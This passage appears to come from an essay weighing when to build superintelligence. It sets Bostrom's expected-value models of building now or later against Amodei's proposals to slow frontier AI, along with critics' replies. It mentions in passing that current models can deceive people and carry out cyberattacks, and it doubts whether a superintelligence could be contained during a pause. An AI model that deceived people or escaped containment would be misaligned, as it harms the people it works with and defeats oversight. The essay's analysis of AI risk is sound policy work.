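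chance of a rescue in time × value of the rescue > harm accepted now

If the rescue is worth 20 times the harm, its chance of arriving in time must exceed 5% for the expected benefit to outweigh the harm. The draft treats this chance as tiny, while many people at AI companies consider it large, and neither side can calculate it. Even a gamble with a good average result can be unfair if the harm falls on people who never agreed to it and may not live to see the rescue.

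### Building now or building later

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most diseases and even reverse ageing. He considers what would be best for people alive today and sets future generations aside.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it succeeds, everyone has the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Building it immediately raises life expectancy, compared with never building it, when:

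```
(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40      so the risk must be below 97%
```

The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the same sum would be:

```
(1 − risk) × 60 > 40         so the risk must be below 33%
```

Never building superintelligence is also a poor comparison, because people could build it later, when it might be safer. A rough comparison of building now and building later needs only three more inputs:

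```
value of building now     =  1 − risk now
value of building later   =  (1 − yearly loss)^years × (1 − risk later)
```

Both values are fractions of what success would be worth today. The yearly loss is the share of that value lost with each year of waiting. For someone who counts only people alive today, it is about 2.5%, because people with 40 years left on average have roughly a one in 40 chance of dying each year. For someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival, individual deaths hardly change the long-term total, so the loss is the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity first, perhaps 0.1%. The comparison leaves out the value of life during the wait, which is small compared with 1,400 years.

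Suppose, with invented figures, that building now carries a 20% risk of catastrophe.

| What counts | Yearly loss | Wait | Risk later | Value now | Value later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 2.5% | 10 years | 10% | 80% | 70% |
| People alive today | 2.5% | 2 years | 10% | 80% | 86% |
| Humanity's survival | 0.1% | 10 years | 10% | 80% | 89% |
| Humanity's survival | 0.1% | 10 years | 20% | 80% | 79% |
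| Humanity's survival, in a very dangerous world | 2% | 10 years | 10% | 80% | 74% |

Waiting is better in the second and third rows and worse in the others. The result depends on how fast the risk falls, how much is lost with each year of waiting, and whose interests count. The size of the benefit makes no difference, because it multiplies both sides equally. If the risk is 20% now, a one-year delay has to bring it below about 18% to be worthwhile for people alive today, but only below 19.9% to be worthwhile for humanity's survival.

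*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* works out the best delay for people alive today under many assumptions. These are some of the results:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | build at once | build at once | build at once |
| 1% | build at once | build at once | wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | wait 8 months | wait 9.4 years | wait 13.8 years |
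| 50% | wait 2.6 years | wait 3.9 years | wait 4.6 years |
| 90% | wait 1.3 years | wait 1.7 years | wait 1.9 years |

The yearly reductions are relative, so a 10% reduction lowers a 20% risk to 18% in the first year. If safety research achieves very little, waiting leads to more deaths without making success more likely. If it works very quickly, a short wait is enough. The best delay is longest when research progresses at a rate between these extremes. In this model, people who value the near future more than the distant future should usually wait longer. A discount rate of 3% a year, for example, lengthens the eight-month delay to 2.6 years.

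Bostrom also thinks that a delay would improve safety more at some times than at others. Before a superintelligence exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have one ready to deploy, they can test it directly and perhaps use its help, so he expects safety to improve fastest at that point. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is therefore to develop the system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. This plan works only if people can safely contain and study the system during the pause, which critics of superintelligence doubt.

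Better medicine from narrow AI would weaken the case for rushing to build superintelligence. Bostrom calculates that if deaths from ageing fell by 90% within five years, fewer people would die during a 50-year wait for safer superintelligence than during a ten-year wait at today's death rates. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although it could change his conclusion more than most of the details he models.

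The decision to count only existing people matters even more. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely, but he was taking an impersonal point of view, which also counts everyone who might live in future. A reply beneath the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, apparently by Bostrom himself, says that he would not defend counting only existing people as the correct view. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do anything a human mind can), finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble even for humanity as a whole, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept much more. Those who decide when to build might therefore take risks that are reasonable for themselves but far too high for their descendants.

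People alive today would not agree on how fast to proceed either. Bostrom notes that those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose by hurrying, while healthy young people can wait. The patient in his surgery comparison decides for herself, whereas a few companies or governments would make the decision about superintelligence for everyone.

### Wanting the benefits and wanting delay

A person can believe in the benefits of AI and still want its builders to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learnt to cure a few years later, so he knows the harm that delay can do. He nevertheless wants companies to improve their models more slowly, so that work on safety can keep up. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) had already written that a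 main reason he concentrated on the risks was that they were all that stood between people and a fundamentally good future.

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about dangerous models from the weak ones they had then. He compares studying those weak models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks researchers can learn a great deal from them. He accepts that each year of delay does harm, but thinks the risk would now fall fast enough to make up for it. On the simple comparison, if the risk is 20% now, a two-year delay would have to reduce it to below about 16% to be worthwhile, even if only people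 alive today counted.

So far Anthropic has committed itself to much less than that. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. The company has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate people from a system they can't stop:

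```
6 generations × 14 days             =  84 days
6 generations × 60 to 90 days       =  360 to 540 days
```

The longer waiting periods would gain about a year, the low end of Amodei's year or two, and the shorter ones less than three months. Häggström thinks even a long delay would be inadequate. He compares the companies to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop rather than slow down. The analogy fits if nobody can tell how close the danger is and slowing down does not help people see it, but Amodei's case rests on the belief that slowing down would help.

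Amodei replies to such pessimism that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices that builders and societies make. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* agrees that carelessness would make the risk worse but objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that care can make it very small. He also runs a company that profits from selling AI, which is a reason to want independent evidence for that claim.

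A delay by one company may not delay anyone else. Suppose that a careful developer could build superintelligence now with a 20% risk of failure but waits, and a careless rival builds it instead with a 30% risk. The chance of success falls from 80% to 70%, even if the careful developer learnt a lot while waiting. Bostrom also suggests that a pause could push work into secret military programmes, or let computing power build up so that progress becomes dangerously sudden when the pause ends.

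According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis expressed support for Amodei's proposal, but Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and the Chinese response was hostile. The first part of Amodei's plan is to have outside evaluators work inside each company with access much like an employee's. The evaluators could not make a rival slow down, but they would make it easier to tell whether a company that had promised to wait was waiting.
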